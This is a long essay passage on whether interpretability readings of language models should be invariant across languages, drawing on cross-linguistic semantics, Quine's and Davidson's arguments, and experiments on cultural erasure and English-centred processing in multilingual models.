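Word lists record which meanings a word can have, but not how often people use it for each. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Text to Thought* that speakers may use two words to communicate different ideas even when a dictionary lists them as equivalents. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, measured use directly for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They represented each word by a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which it appears in its language's Wikipedia.

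1. Find the 100 words closest to the word in the first language, and record how close each one is.
2. Translate those neighbours into the second language, and record how close they are to the translated word.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of closeness scores.
4. Repeat in the other direction and average the two correlations.

The English word "beautiful" is close to "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French "beau" is further from the French translations of those words (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20), which lowers the alignment between "beautiful" and "beau". The next table gives averages over all pairs of languages.

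| Meaning | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Numbers, time words and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

These scores look low partly because the method is noisy. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, the average was only 0.53, and "rustle" scored 0. A score of 0.37 for "dog" is therefore fairly good, and the 0.12 for "feather" may be low partly because people seldom write about feathers.

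Words for numbers, time and kinship vary least in meaning across languages. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to the internal structure of these domains. In all languages that count in tens, "five" and "ten" must have much the same relation to each other, and a few dimensions such as sex and generation organise the words for close relatives. No comparable structure determines how "branch" relates to words with similar meanings.

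Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between concreteness and alignment; words for things that people can see and touch matched no better than abstract words. But Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones in Wikipedia text from 35 languages. They also found that relationships between words within a domain are more similar across languages than relationships between domains. The results on concreteness may differ because of the choice of comparison words, since a nearest-neighbour measure and a measure that spans whole domains test different parts of a word's meaning. Until someone resolves this difference, researchers can't assume that concrete concepts are safe to test by translation.

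Some of the misalignment is systematic. Words matched better between languages whose speakers had more similar cultures, as measured by 92 non-linguistic traits such as marriage customs and ways of getting food. Culture, geography and the history of the languages together explained 36% of the variation in alignment between language pairs. The link with culture was strongest for food and drink, time, animals and the body. For emotion words it was too weak to distinguish from chance, so broad cultural similarity is a poor guide to whether two languages' words for "anger" match in meaning.

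Some of this variation may not reflect differences in meaning. People in two neighbouring countries may write about dogs in similar ways because they both keep them for hunting, even if "dog" means the same thing everywhere. Thompson and colleagues compared their measure with people's ratings of how similar translated words are, and found correlations of 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs. The measure therefore correlates with bilingual people's ratings, but explains only about a tenth of the variation in them.

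On the same test, an alignment measure based on colexification explained 6.5 times less of the variation in the Dutch–English ratings and wasn't significantly related to cultural similarity. Two languages can both have a word with senses A and B, even if speakers of one nearly always use it for A and speakers of the other for B. A dictionary may also list a sense that nobody now uses. So the emotion networks are good evidence that languages group emotions differently, but they don't measure how differently people in two places use the word for anger today.

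### Meanings and climate

Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, asked which aspects of a word's meaning vary. They scored words on 13 dimensions that brain research has linked to processing meaning: colour, shape, taste, smell, sound, touch, bodily movement, time, space, number, thinking, emotion and social life. The word for ROSE, for example, scores high on smell if people use it in contexts similar to those of smell words.

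They first used text in 53 languages. The average correlation between two languages was about 0.56 with these 13 dimensions, about 0.40 when they compared each word with all the others on the list, and about 0.32 when they compared it with only its 100 nearest neighbours. Sets of 13 dimensions built from random words almost never did as well, so having fewer dimensions doesn't explain the higher agreement.

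They then asked 253 speakers of eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, to rate 207 basic concepts on the same dimensions. A pattern common to all participants accounted for 65.8% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between languages for 4.2%.

The differences were small but systematic. In 29 languages with full data, the difference in climate between the places where two languages are spoken was the best single predictor of how far their meanings differed, with a standardised effect of 0.28, compared with 0.22 for the languages' history. Culture and geographic distance had no significant effect of their own. The effect of climate was larger in the ratings (0.53), though these covered only eight languages, which give 28 pairs. Words in tropical regions had stronger associations with smell and social life, and words in colder regions with emotion and touch.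 This was true of concepts in general, not only those with an obvious connection to the weather, like SUN.

The apparent effect of climate may still be due to something else that varies with it. The text study assigns each language a single location, which is a crude measure for languages spoken on several continents. When Fu and colleagues used text that included film subtitles, culture became a significant predictor too. Thompson and colleagues had found an effect of culture without testing climate, so some of the effect attributed to one might be due to the other. This matters little for the objection, because if either predicts how meanings differ, some differences that a translation test counts as errors in a reading may be real differences in meaning.

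Fu and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that languages in colder regions more often have separate words for hand and arm. Russian is an obvious exception, so researchers can't rely on climate to predict whether a particular language has separate words.

### Different words for the same concepts

Defenders of translation tests can reasonably reply that a difference in words need not be a difference in concepts. English speakers call both a mother's brother and a father's brother "uncle", but they can still think about the difference. Languages with a separate word for each make the distinction easier to express.

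The best-known evidence comes from a study of household containers. In *The Relation of Similarity to Naming* (1997), Steven Sloman, Barbara Malt and Meiyi Shi showed 60 common containers to Chinese and American participants. They wanted to separate recognising what kind of thing an object is, which they took to depend on its similarity to other objects, from choosing a name for it. The two groups grouped the containers differently by name, and no single Chinese word picked out the same objects as the American participants' "bottle". But they largely agreed on which containers were similar. Malt, Sloman and others later added speakers of Argentinian Spanish, who used several names for the objects that English speakers called bottles. Again, the groups agreed much more about similarity than about names.

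Names can diverge in this way because they have their own histories. For example, a company that starts selling shampoo in a plastic tub may keep calling the container a bottle, and customers will call it that too, without changing what they think it resembles.

Thompson and colleagues' results for numbers provide another example. Number words from 50 upwards aligned less well between languages that build them differently, and Danish numbers with remnants of counting in twenties aligned less well with other languages than regular Danish ones did. Yet differently built words can name the same number. The French for 80, "quatre-vingts", literally means "four twenties", but it names the same number as "eighty". Here the measure detected a difference in the words and how people use them, although the concept is the same.

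For interpretability, the reply means that a label such as "bottle" could refer either to the set of objects that English speakers call bottles or to a region in the space of similarities that Chinese and English speakers share. A correct reading of the English category should change when the text is about Chinese names, but a correct reading of the shared similarities should not. A researcher has to decide which of the two a feature is supposed to represent before counting a change across languages for or against it.

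Some evidence suggests that differences in meaning go beyond the choice of words. Lewis et al. also analysed essays that 38,500 people with different native languages wrote for an English proficiency test. Meanings again varied less within domains than between them. We would expect this pattern if people brought different concepts to the same vocabulary, but also if they were translating in their heads and using "angry" wherever they would use their own language's word.

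### Emotions and moral terms

The container result may not extend far beyond objects. Experimenters can have people sort photographs of bottles and jars without using the objects' names. For emotions, they can use faces or recorded voices, but a face doesn't show whether someone is angry at an injustice or envious of a rival. To convey that, experimenters have to describe the situation, which makes the task depend on language again.

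The existing evidence suggests that emotion concepts are partly shared across languages. All the language families in the 2019 study distinguished pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, as we would expect if people share the basic experience, but they differed in which unpleasant emotions they grouped together. The container studies suggest that some of this variation is only in naming, though they don't show how much.

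Moral terms are even more difficult. Suppose one community uses its word for "lie" only when the speaker knows a statement is false, while another uses the word usually translated as "lie" for honest mistakes too, and blames people for both. They could agree about every fact of a case, including what the speaker believed, and still disagree about whether it was a lie. Part of what makes something a lie is that people treat it as one, so it would be odd to say the communities have the same concept and merely name it differently.

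This difference would affect a deception probe. If speakers of the second language labelled their own examples, they would label honest mistakes as lies. A probe trained on English would miss these, and its low score would reflect a real difference between the two words. If the researcher instead translated English examples and kept the English labels, the test would hide that difference, and the probe would look more universal than the concept it was meant to detect.

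### What listeners' brains share

Researchers can use brain imaging to look for shared concepts without asking people to name or sort anything. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used recordings from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in a scanner in their native English, Mandarin Chinese or French. They matched about 1,650 sentences across the three versions.

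For each language, the researchers recorded the activations for the story's words in a version of BERT, an early language model, trained only on that language. For each listener, they then used eight of the book's nine sections to fit a model that predicted brain activity from these activations. To test what the languages shared, they used an English listener's model to predict activity during the ninth section, and compared its predictions with the brain activity of the French and Chinese listeners at the same sentences.

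The predictions carried over to the other two groups in regions involved in language and in following a story. They were slightly less accurate than within one language, especially in areas that process speech sounds, which differ between the languages. The groups were made up of different people and each BERT model had seen only one language, so neither a bilingual brain nor a multilingual model can explain the result.

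The match is good evidence that speakers of different languages represent much of a story in similar ways, but it doesn't show that they share any particular concept. The listeners all heard about the same prince, fox and rose in the same order, so brain activity that followed the scene or the mood would transfer between languages even if the French and Chinese words for a certain feeling differed in meaning. Zada and colleagues call the match "far from perfect". They also point out that they used a single book written for children and young adults, and that its translators tried to preserve the meaning of the French, both of which could hide differences.

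Differences did appear when they compared more languages. They had the story translated into 55 others and used a multilingual BERT to predict the same brain activity. Germanic languages gave better predictions for English listeners, and Romance languages for French ones. Some of this pattern may come from grammar or from the translations, which were made from the English text, but a representation completely independent of language wouldn't produce it.

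Both sides of the argument can accept partial sharing of this kind. Defenders of translation tests can point out that differences between languages accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in Fu and colleagues' ratings, while the shared pattern accounted for almost 16 times as much. Their opponents can answer that 4.2% is an average over all the concepts, most of which are like STONE and WATER. If the differences were concentrated in a tenth of the concepts, they would make up 42% of the variation in those. Fu and colleagues found that the effects of climate were spread widely across concepts, which makes such extreme concentration unlikely, but their list of basic words contains few of the emotional and moral terms for which it would matter most. A separate, philosophical question is whether any further fact could settle if two such words mean the same.

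### How much agreement to expect

If the amount of sharing varies by domain, so should the score that a correct reading can be expected to reach.

| Reading | Human evidence | What to expect of a correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, days, close relatives | Best-aligned domains in Thompson and colleagues' study | Close agreement in nearly all languages |
| Pleasant or unpleasant emotion | A main distinction in every language family studied | Close agreement |
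| Anger as opposed to envy or hate | Links between these emotions differ by family | Agreement for some pairs of languages only |
| Hand as opposed to arm | Many languages use one word | Agreement only where both languages make the distinction or the context does |

A failure is therefore weaker evidence against a reading in some domains than in others, just as a miss is weaker evidence in Serbian Cyrillic than in English. If a wrong reading again passes with probability 0.3 and a correct reading of a number passes with probability 0.95, a failure divides the odds that the reading is correct by 14. If a correct reading of anger would pass with probability 0.6, a failure divides the odds by less than 2. After one failure, a researcher could reasonably discard the reading of the number but not the reading of anger.

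The expected score also needs a ceiling, which is the score a language gets when compared with itself. Thompson and colleagues' measure gave only 0.53 for English against English, so 0.9 would be too high to expect for English against French. For a probe, the ceiling is its score on new examples that speakers of the original language wrote independently.

Averages for a domain are only a starting point. *Large-scale data study offers insight into cross-cultural thinking and communication*, Steimer's (2023) report on the work by Lewis et al., gives "hand" as an example of a concrete meaning that varies little between languages. That may be true across 35 languages, but a feature for hands will still match "ruka" imperfectly, because "ruka" can also mean the arm.

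## Whether there is one language-neutral truth for a reading to match

Whether a reading should be the same in two languages depends on what it has to match. If a researcher labels a feature "water", three kinds of fact could make that label right or wrong. The first is what the model represents and uses as it processes a text. The second is what a community means by a word, such as the English "water" or the Japanese "mizu". The third is a property in the world, which for water is being H₂O.

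The objection that languages express different concepts is about what speakers mean. It may not apply to a reading that only has to match the model's own state.

### Water, anger and politeness

Japanese speakers call cold water "mizu" and hot water "oyu". A feature that fires equally on both is accurate as a reading of H₂O but too broad as a reading of "mizu". It is also accurate as a reading of the model if the model treats hot and cold water as the same substance. English usage doesn't follow the chemistry either. A cup of tea contains a higher proportion of H₂O than sea water does, but English speakers call only the sea water "water".

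Suppose a language has one word for both anger and envy, and a speaker uses it to describe a woman whose sister has just won a prize. The woman is envious but not angry. A feature that tracks the word will fire, which correctly reflects what the speaker said but would be wrong as a sign that the woman is angry. If the model has taken the sentence to mean that she is sad, a reading of "sadness" would be accurate about the model but wrong about both the word's meaning and the woman's emotion.

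Politeness is different because what counts as polite depends on the community. A customer who says "Tu peux m'aider ?" to a French bank clerk is rude, because "tu" is the form for friends and children. The usual English translation, "Can you help me?", is polite. A model that had learned about politeness mainly from English might ignore "tu" and represent both sentences as polite. A reading of "polite" for both would then correctly describe the model's representation, even though the French sentence is rude.

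If a model has learned a popular misconception, it may represent a false statement as true, and a truth probe that classifies the statement as true is reading the model correctly. Researchers usually label their training statements by the facts, for instance that Paris is in France, and then draw conclusions about the model, which works only where the model represents those facts correctly.

### Quine's linguist

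The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there is always a fact about what speakers mean. He imagined a linguist translating a completely unknown language with no interpreter or related language to help. His argument, as set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, runs roughly as follows.

1. The linguist's only evidence is what people say and do in circumstances that anyone can observe.
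2. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions, and notes when the speaker agrees.
3. If the speaker agrees only when there is a rabbit, the linguist can translate the whole utterance as "There's a rabbit".
4. This doesn't show what the word "gavagai" refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Anyone who points at one of these points at the others too.
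5. A second linguist could therefore translate "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" and adjust the rest of the translation manual until it fits everything the speakers say and do.
6. There is nothing to meaning beyond such behaviour, so no fact makes one manual right and the other wrong.

The linguist cannot decide between the manuals by pointing to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and the foot belong to one rabbit but are different parts, so the answer would help if the manuals agreed on how to translate the local expression for sameness. But they can translate that differently as well.

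| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| The expression for sameness | is the same as | belongs to the same animal as |
| The question | Is this rabbit the same as that one? | Does this rabbit part belong to the same animal as that one? |
| The answer that fits | Yes | Yes |

In *Pursuit of Truth* (1992), Quine points out that this example shows only that reference is indeterminate, because the two manuals agree about the sentence as a whole. His stronger and more controversial claim is that two manuals could fit all the speakers' behaviour and still give conflicting translations of whole sentences.

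His argument for this claim starts from two scientific theories, A and B, that predict exactly the same observations but disagree about things nobody can observe. Suppose two linguists who both believe A translate what the local people say about nature. One concludes that the locals believe A, and the other that they believe B. Both translations fit everything the locals say about observable events, so no behaviour favours either translation.

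Noam Chomsky objected that this is the normal situation in science, where the evidence always fits more than one theory, and that nobody concludes from it that there are no facts about nature. Quine replied that even after we accept a theory of nature, and so settle what the physical facts are, the choice between the two translations is still open. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

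Quine admitted he had no real example of conflicting translation manuals, since hardly anyone translates an unknown language from scratch and nobody will do it twice for the same language. He cited two artificial cases instead. One is based on measurement in unusual systems of geometry. The other swaps affirmation with negation, "and" with "or", and "all" with "some" throughout the translation. He thought the second was weaker because the linguist has to treat every sentence the speakers volunteer as a denial.

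### What this means for calling two sentences the same in meaning

If Quine is right, two sentences have the same meaning only relative to a translation manual. The premise that translation keeps a text's meaning then depends on which manual the translator uses.

The problem is less serious for some sentences than for others. Rival translation manuals will differ least on "It's raining", because its use depends on what everyone present can observe. Quine also thought that a linguist could identify words such as "not" and "and" from behaviour. An expression is a negation if adding it turns sentences that people accept into sentences that they reject, and vice versa. The negation direction that Nguyen and colleagues found can therefore be checked against about as firm a standard as Quine's argument allows, and a much firmer one than is available for a reading of "curved space" or "injustice".

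Quine's argument is also weaker support than it may seem for the objection that translation equivalents differ in meaning. The difference between "ruka" and "hand" shows in behaviour, because Russian speakers also use "ruka" for an arm. Quine was concerned with choices between translations that both account for all such behaviour. He expected these choices to cause little trouble in practice, because linguists assume that other people think much like them until there is evidence otherwise.

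Many philosophers reject the premise that there is nothing to meaning beyond observable behaviour. Dolan (1967) argued that Quine's criteria leave out much of the information relevant to judging a translation manual, so indeterminacy doesn't follow from them. Other critics, including John Searle, object to what the argument implies about our own words. Quine accepted that the argument applies in principle to our own language, since we could translate English into the unknown language with one manual and back into English with the other. There would then be no definite fact about whether English speakers mean rabbits or rabbit parts, which the critics find unbelievable.

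### Whether internal states add facts

Unlike Quine's linguist, who could only watch and listen, interpretability researchers can record and change every activation in a model, so they may have access to facts that would settle a translation. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, discusses both sides of whether such facts would settle a translation for the small neural networks of the time.

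The philosopher Paul Churchland thought internal states could settle the matter. He relied on a method that Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell had developed for comparing networks of different sizes. Suppose one network has a single internal unit and represents three things, A, B and C, by the values 0, 50 and 100. Another has two units and represents them by (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The method compares the distances between activations within each network, because the activations themselves can't be compared directly across networks.

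| Pair | Distance in the first network | Distance in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 42 |
| A and C | 100 | 80 |
| B and C | 50 | 58 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.91, so the networks arrange the three things in similar ways. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with one to ten internal units to name colours from differently coded inputs. The distances were highly correlated throughout.

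Churchland proposed that two networks have the same concepts if rotating, shifting or reflecting one network's activations makes them coincide with the other's when both receive the same inputs. He believed this was a criterion for accurate translation. Zhou and colleagues did something close to his test when they fitted a rotation between separately trained language models. The rotation matched most sentences to their translations, though the activations were far from coinciding.

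Quine held that internal states don't matter to meaning. People learn a language by observing and correcting each other's behaviour, so their brains can be wired quite differently as long as they use the language in the same way. Calvo Garzon also defends the indeterminacy of reference, but he accepts facts about the brain as relevant evidence and argues that they still allow more than one mapping between the concepts of two networks.

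Riemenschneider and Frank's artificial number languages provide a small example of rival manuals. Thousands of ways of matching the numbers in the two languages preserved addition, but only one also preserved comparisons of size. This suggests that more relations can remove the indeterminacy. But a follower of Quine could reply that any of the other matchings would fit again if we also changed the translation of "larger", just as the second linguist changed the translation of "the same".

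Access to a model's internals settles whether it uses the same state for the English "rabbit" and the French "lapin", which its behaviour might leave open. Activation patching can test this directly. Quine's reason for ignoring people's internal wiring concerns what words mean in a public language, so it doesn't apply to this question, which is about the wiring itself.

Access to a model's internals doesn't settle whether the shared state represents rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, since the model would compute the same numbers either way. This hardly matters for interpretability. If no text or intervention could distinguish two labels, someone who uses the feature to monitor a model will make the same predictions with either. The labels researchers need to tell apart, such as "deception" and "mentions money", lead to different predictions.

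### Davidson's argument against wholly different schemes

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can't make sense of speakers of different languages having concepts with nothing in common, a possibility that the uncertainty of translation might suggest. A *conceptual scheme* is a system of categories that people supposedly use to organise their experience. Davidson takes two schemes to be different only if the languages that express them can't be translated into each other, and he first considers what a complete failure of translation would be.

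We would need some reason to think the untranslatable sounds were a language. Speaking involves detailed beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how we could attribute these to people without translating anything they say. Davidson accepts this but wants a fuller argument, so he looks for another way to recognise a foreign scheme.

One suggestion is that a scheme *organises* the world. Organising something, such as a closet, means arranging the things in it, so two languages that organise the same world must pick out some of the same things. This gives a translator somewhere to start.

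The other suggestion is that a scheme *fits* all possible evidence. Davidson argues that this only means the scheme is true. A completely foreign scheme would then have to be largely true but untranslatable. But he says we have no understanding of truth in another language apart from translation. For example, to explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, we translate it into English and say it is true if snow is white.

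Translation can partly fail, but we can recognise such failures only against a background of agreement. Davidson imagines two friends watching a ketch sail past. One says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. The speaker may have mistaken one for the other or use the word "yawl" differently. The listener can consider either explanation only by assuming that the speaker is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat and it is moving. Philosophers call this assumption the *principle of charity*.

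According to the argument, something can be a language only if we could recognise it as one. Someone who thinks there could be languages beyond human understanding will not accept this. The claim that understanding requires a good deal of agreement is easier to accept for human languages, which people do translate.

Davidson accepts that one language may have a simple word that no word in another language matches, and says that we can describe the mismatch because both languages are about the same objects. "Ruka" and "hand" are an example. He also doesn't conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme. He argues that if it makes no sense to say that schemes are different, it makes no sense to say that they are the same either. Researchers therefore can't use his argument to show that there is a single set of concepts for readings to match.

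He also argues that no general principle decides whether people who disagree have different beliefs or different concepts. This affects readings of moral terms. If a community applies its word for "lie" to honest mistakes, we could say that the word means something broader than "lie", or that the community has an unusual view of what lying is. On the first description, an English deception probe that does not flag honest mistakes measures a different concept from the community's. On the second, it measures the right concept, but its readings differ from the community's judgments. The researcher may have to choose a description before scoring the probe.

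### Building different concepts from the same parts

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard give a more definite account of what languages share. They argue that every language contains the same small set of meanings that cannot be defined in simpler terms, along with shared rules for combining them. They call these meanings *semantic primes* and list about 65, including FEEL, THINK, WANT, DO, GOOD, BAD and BECAUSE. The primes and rules form a miniature language, the *Natural Semantic Metalanguage* (NSM), in which it should be possible to define every other word.

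The first assumption is that people can explain the meanings of a language's words in that language. A good definition uses simpler words than the one it defines. A chain of definitions can't go on forever or return to where it started, so it must end in words that nobody can define further. The claim that these final meanings are the same in all languages is separate and needs evidence from many languages.

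A simplified definition of "She is angry with someone" in this style might be:

1. She thinks about someone like this:
2. "This person did something bad.
3. I don't want this person to do things like this.
4. I want to do something to this person because of this."
5. Because she thinks like this, she feels something bad.

We could define envy by keeping lines 1 and 5 and replacing the thoughts between them with "Something good happened to this person. It didn't happen to me. I want things like this to happen to me." If a language has one word for both emotions, that word might have two meanings, one for each definition, or a single broader meaning, closer to "She thinks something about another person, and because of this she feels something bad."

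*Language* (2012), an article on emotion research, argues that supposedly equivalent words for emotions such as anger often differ in meaning, and that definitions of this kind can state exactly what the words share and where they differ. According to a summary on the NSM Approach website, Wierzbicka proposed as a working hypothesis that all languages have words that overlap in meaning with "angry", "afraid" and "ashamed" but are not identical to them. She also hypothesized that all languages have a word for FEEL and can describe feelings as good or bad.

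If this is right, correct readings of "feels something bad" should agree across languages even where correct readings of "angry" don't. Translation tests would be reliable for the primes, but for other concepts only where the definitions match across languages. But a model need not build its concepts from the same parts as the definitions. It could represent "anger" as a single direction in its activations, with no separate part for "feels something bad".

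The main criticism is that the theory may assume the sameness of meaning it is meant to establish. Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) acknowledges that some languages use one word for two primes, such as FEEL and HEAR. Supporters say such a word has two separate meanings. But it could instead have one broader meaning that English divides, as it does with "ruka". If supporters can always explain a missing word as a second meaning of another word, it is hard to see what evidence could count against a prime. They can reply that the two meanings combine with other words in different ways, which is evidence linguists can check. A follower of Quine would object that linguists have to interpret the grammar too.

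Goddard accepts that critics can dispute the assumption that natural languages are adequate for defining their own words, but he proposes adopting it and seeing how far it goes. For now, the primes are better treated as a hypothesis about which readings should be stable across languages than as a list of known universal concepts.

### One shared concept or several

Even local differences in meaning prevent invariance from being a universal standard for readings of speakers' concepts. If two communities use a pair of words differently, a reading that is the same for both must be wrong about at least one of them. Davidson's argument and a shared set of primes don't change this, because both allow such differences.

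Readings of a model's own states can still have a ground truth. Two models might both handle English and a language whose word for "lie" also covers honest mistakes. The first uses a single state for both words, and the second has a separate state for each. A reading of "lie" that is the same in both languages would be accurate for the first model, even though that model misunderstands how at least one of the communities uses its word. An accurate reading of the second model would change with the language.

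To find out which kind of model they have, a researcher could tell it a story about an honest mistake in both languages and ask each time whether the speaker lied. The model with two states should answer "no" in English and "yes" in the other language, while the model with a single state should give the same answer in both. Patching the relevant state from one language into the other should change the answer only in the model with two states. Real models may fall between these cases, with a state that is partly shared or shared only at some layers, but this would still be a fact about the model.

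A test's labels should record the same kind of fact that the conclusion is about. Testing whether a model is deceiving its users requires labels based on the model's own state, while detecting rude messages in French requires labels based on what French speakers consider rude. If translated examples keep their English labels, a probe's score on them measures its agreement with English speakers' concept. To draw a conclusion about the model from that score, a researcher also has to show that the model has the same concept in both languages.

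## When a model agrees with itself because it has lost a real difference

Suppose someone in Spain asks a model in Spanish which number to call in an emergency, and someone in the United States asks it the same question in English. The model correctly answers 112 in Spanish and 911 in English. If further training makes it answer 911 in both languages, a probe that predicts the model's answer from its activations will start to give the same result in both. The model has become worse, even though the probe remains accurate.

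Both objections apply when a reading passes a translation test even though the right answer differs between the languages. The reading passes because it matches the model's own state, one of the three things a reading might have to match, but that state no longer fits the speakers' situation. The same can happen to a concept, as with the model that had a single state for "lie" and for a word that also covers honest mistakes.

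### Training a model to agree

Developers often train multilingual models to treat a text and its translation alike, so that facts learned in English become available in other languages. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) measured a harm of this training that they call *cultural erasure*, the loss of answers that should differ with the language of the question. They distinguish universal questions, such as what percentage of the body is water, from culturally adaptive ones, such as what the emergency number is, whose answers should depend on where the speaker probably lives.

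Han and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, a 48-layer model from Google, in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. For each language, they used about 14,000 universal questions in the style of an exam and about 20,000 cultural questions on everyday life in particular countries. They removed the country's name from the cultural questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language. Before any alignment, the model answered 58.9% of the universal questions and 47.6% of the cultural ones correctly. The table shows how many percentage points each of four alignment methods added to or subtracted from these scores.

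| Method | What it does | Universal | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual instruction tuning | Trains on 6,000 English requests and replies, translated into the six languages | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Middle-layer alignment | Also trains the model to give translations similar activations at layer 24 | +2.3 | −2.7 |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | Trains the model to prefer replies in the language of the question | +1.9 | −3.4 |
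| English steering | Pushes activations towards English at layer 20, without training | +0.3 | −0.6 |

Every method improved answers to the universal questions and worsened answers to the cultural ones, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the worse cultural answers. About 40% of the cultural questions offered an American or British answer, and all three trained models chose that answer more often as training went on.

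It is less clear that stronger alignment caused the larger losses. Han and colleagues trained the two models with the biggest losses at ten times the learning rate of the instruction-tuned one, so these models may have lost more because training changed them more. The losses also varied between languages. Cross-lingual optimisation lowered the score by 7.2 points in Arabic and 0.7 in Chinese. The Arabic test accepted only the Algerian answer, so it may have marked wrong some answers that are right for Egypt.

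These questions are about facts rather than the meanings of words. "Emergency number" means the same in Spanish as in English, and only the number differs. The experiment therefore shows that alignment can remove differences a model should keep, but not that any two concepts merged.

### Recovering some of the difference

Han and colleagues next reduced the activations to two dimensions and plotted them to see where in the model the languages mixed. On universal questions, the aligned models' activations for different languages mixed in the middle layers, around layer 20. On cultural questions, the languages stayed mostly separate there and began to mix only in deeper layers, around layer 28.

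They then tried to restore the local answers by steering. For each of 100 questions, they took the activation with the country named and subtracted the activation without it, then averaged the differences across questions. Adding this average at layer 28 raised the original model's score on cultural questions from 47.6% to 55.3% and slightly raised its score on universal ones. Adding the equivalent vector at layer 20 raised the cultural score to only 48.7%. Their final method, surgical steering, pushes towards English at layer 20 and towards local answers at layer 28. With it, the original model scored 55.4% on cultural questions and 59.4% on universal ones.

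The gain of almost 8 points is more than twice the loss from cross-lingual optimisation, so even before alignment the model encoded many local answers that it didn't give. A model can give the same answer in every language and still encode the difference, and an intervention can reveal information that the final answer doesn't show.

Surgical steering also raised the score of the model trained with cross-lingual optimisation, from 44.3% to 50.9%. But that model remained 4.5 points behind the original model with the same steering, a wider gap than before. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment suppresses some cultural knowledge and destroys some. The claim that it destroys knowledge is less well supported, because they tried only one kind of intervention, and knowledge that a fixed vector fails to recover may still be there.

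### A second language can change the first

A model's English concepts may already differ slightly from those of English speakers. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained 40 small models of identical design, each with 310 million parameters. Some learned only English, and others learned English together with Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

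They aligned each pair of models with a rotation and compared where the two placed 1,000 English concepts on 50 contrasts, such as white against red. For one contrast, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is

$$D = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{w}\left|\, x^a_w\cdot u^a - x^b_w\cdot u^b \,\right|$$

where $x_w$ is the activation for concept $w$ and $u$ is the direction from one end of the contrast to the other. Models that differ only in their random starting values also disagree, so the researchers subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models. What remains is the extra disagreement that comes with a second language.

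| What the two models shared | Typical disagreement between English-only models | Extra disagreement with a second language |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English, different documents | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training, same documents | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training, different documents | 3.20 | 0.32 |

The extra disagreement was positive in all 32 comparisons (eight languages under four conditions) and largest in the middle layers. But it was small, at 7% to 17% of the disagreement that random starting values produce anyway. The comparisons also depend on the same few English-only models, and each bilingual condition had only one run, so the 32 positive results are weaker evidence than they may seem.

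The concepts came from areas such as religion, food, kinship and law, where culture might be expected to matter. As a control, the researchers repeated the measurement with 100 physical words, including parts of the body. These moved slightly more than the cultural concepts (0.48 against 0.39 on average), so the effect is not specifically cultural. It could still involve meaning, since languages also differ in how they name body parts, as "ruka" shows. Alternatively, a small model that learns two languages may just have less room for each.

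If Chinese text shifted the English "wedding dress" towards red, and English text shifted its Chinese equivalent towards white, a reading could agree across the two languages without matching either community's concept. Nobody has shown that this happens. The experiment measured how far English concepts moved, but did not test whether translations moved closer together or whether the models' answers changed.

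### Do models think in English?

A model would be especially likely to lose differences between languages if it converted every text into something close to English before processing it. Researchers disagree about whether models do this.

Much of the evidence comes from the *logit lens*, which takes an activation $h$ from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it early:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h)$$

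Here $W$ is the table of numbers the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable token is the one the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the lens to four models as they wrote sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the French ones. Grammatical words such as "le" and "du" usually didn't appear in English first. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on more languages. Shared spelling can't explain these figures, because Mandarin and English use different scripts.

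Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the language the model was writing in. They conclude that models make their key decisions in a space shaped by English. But the models were trained on far more English than any other language, so English sentences may simply give cleaner vectors.

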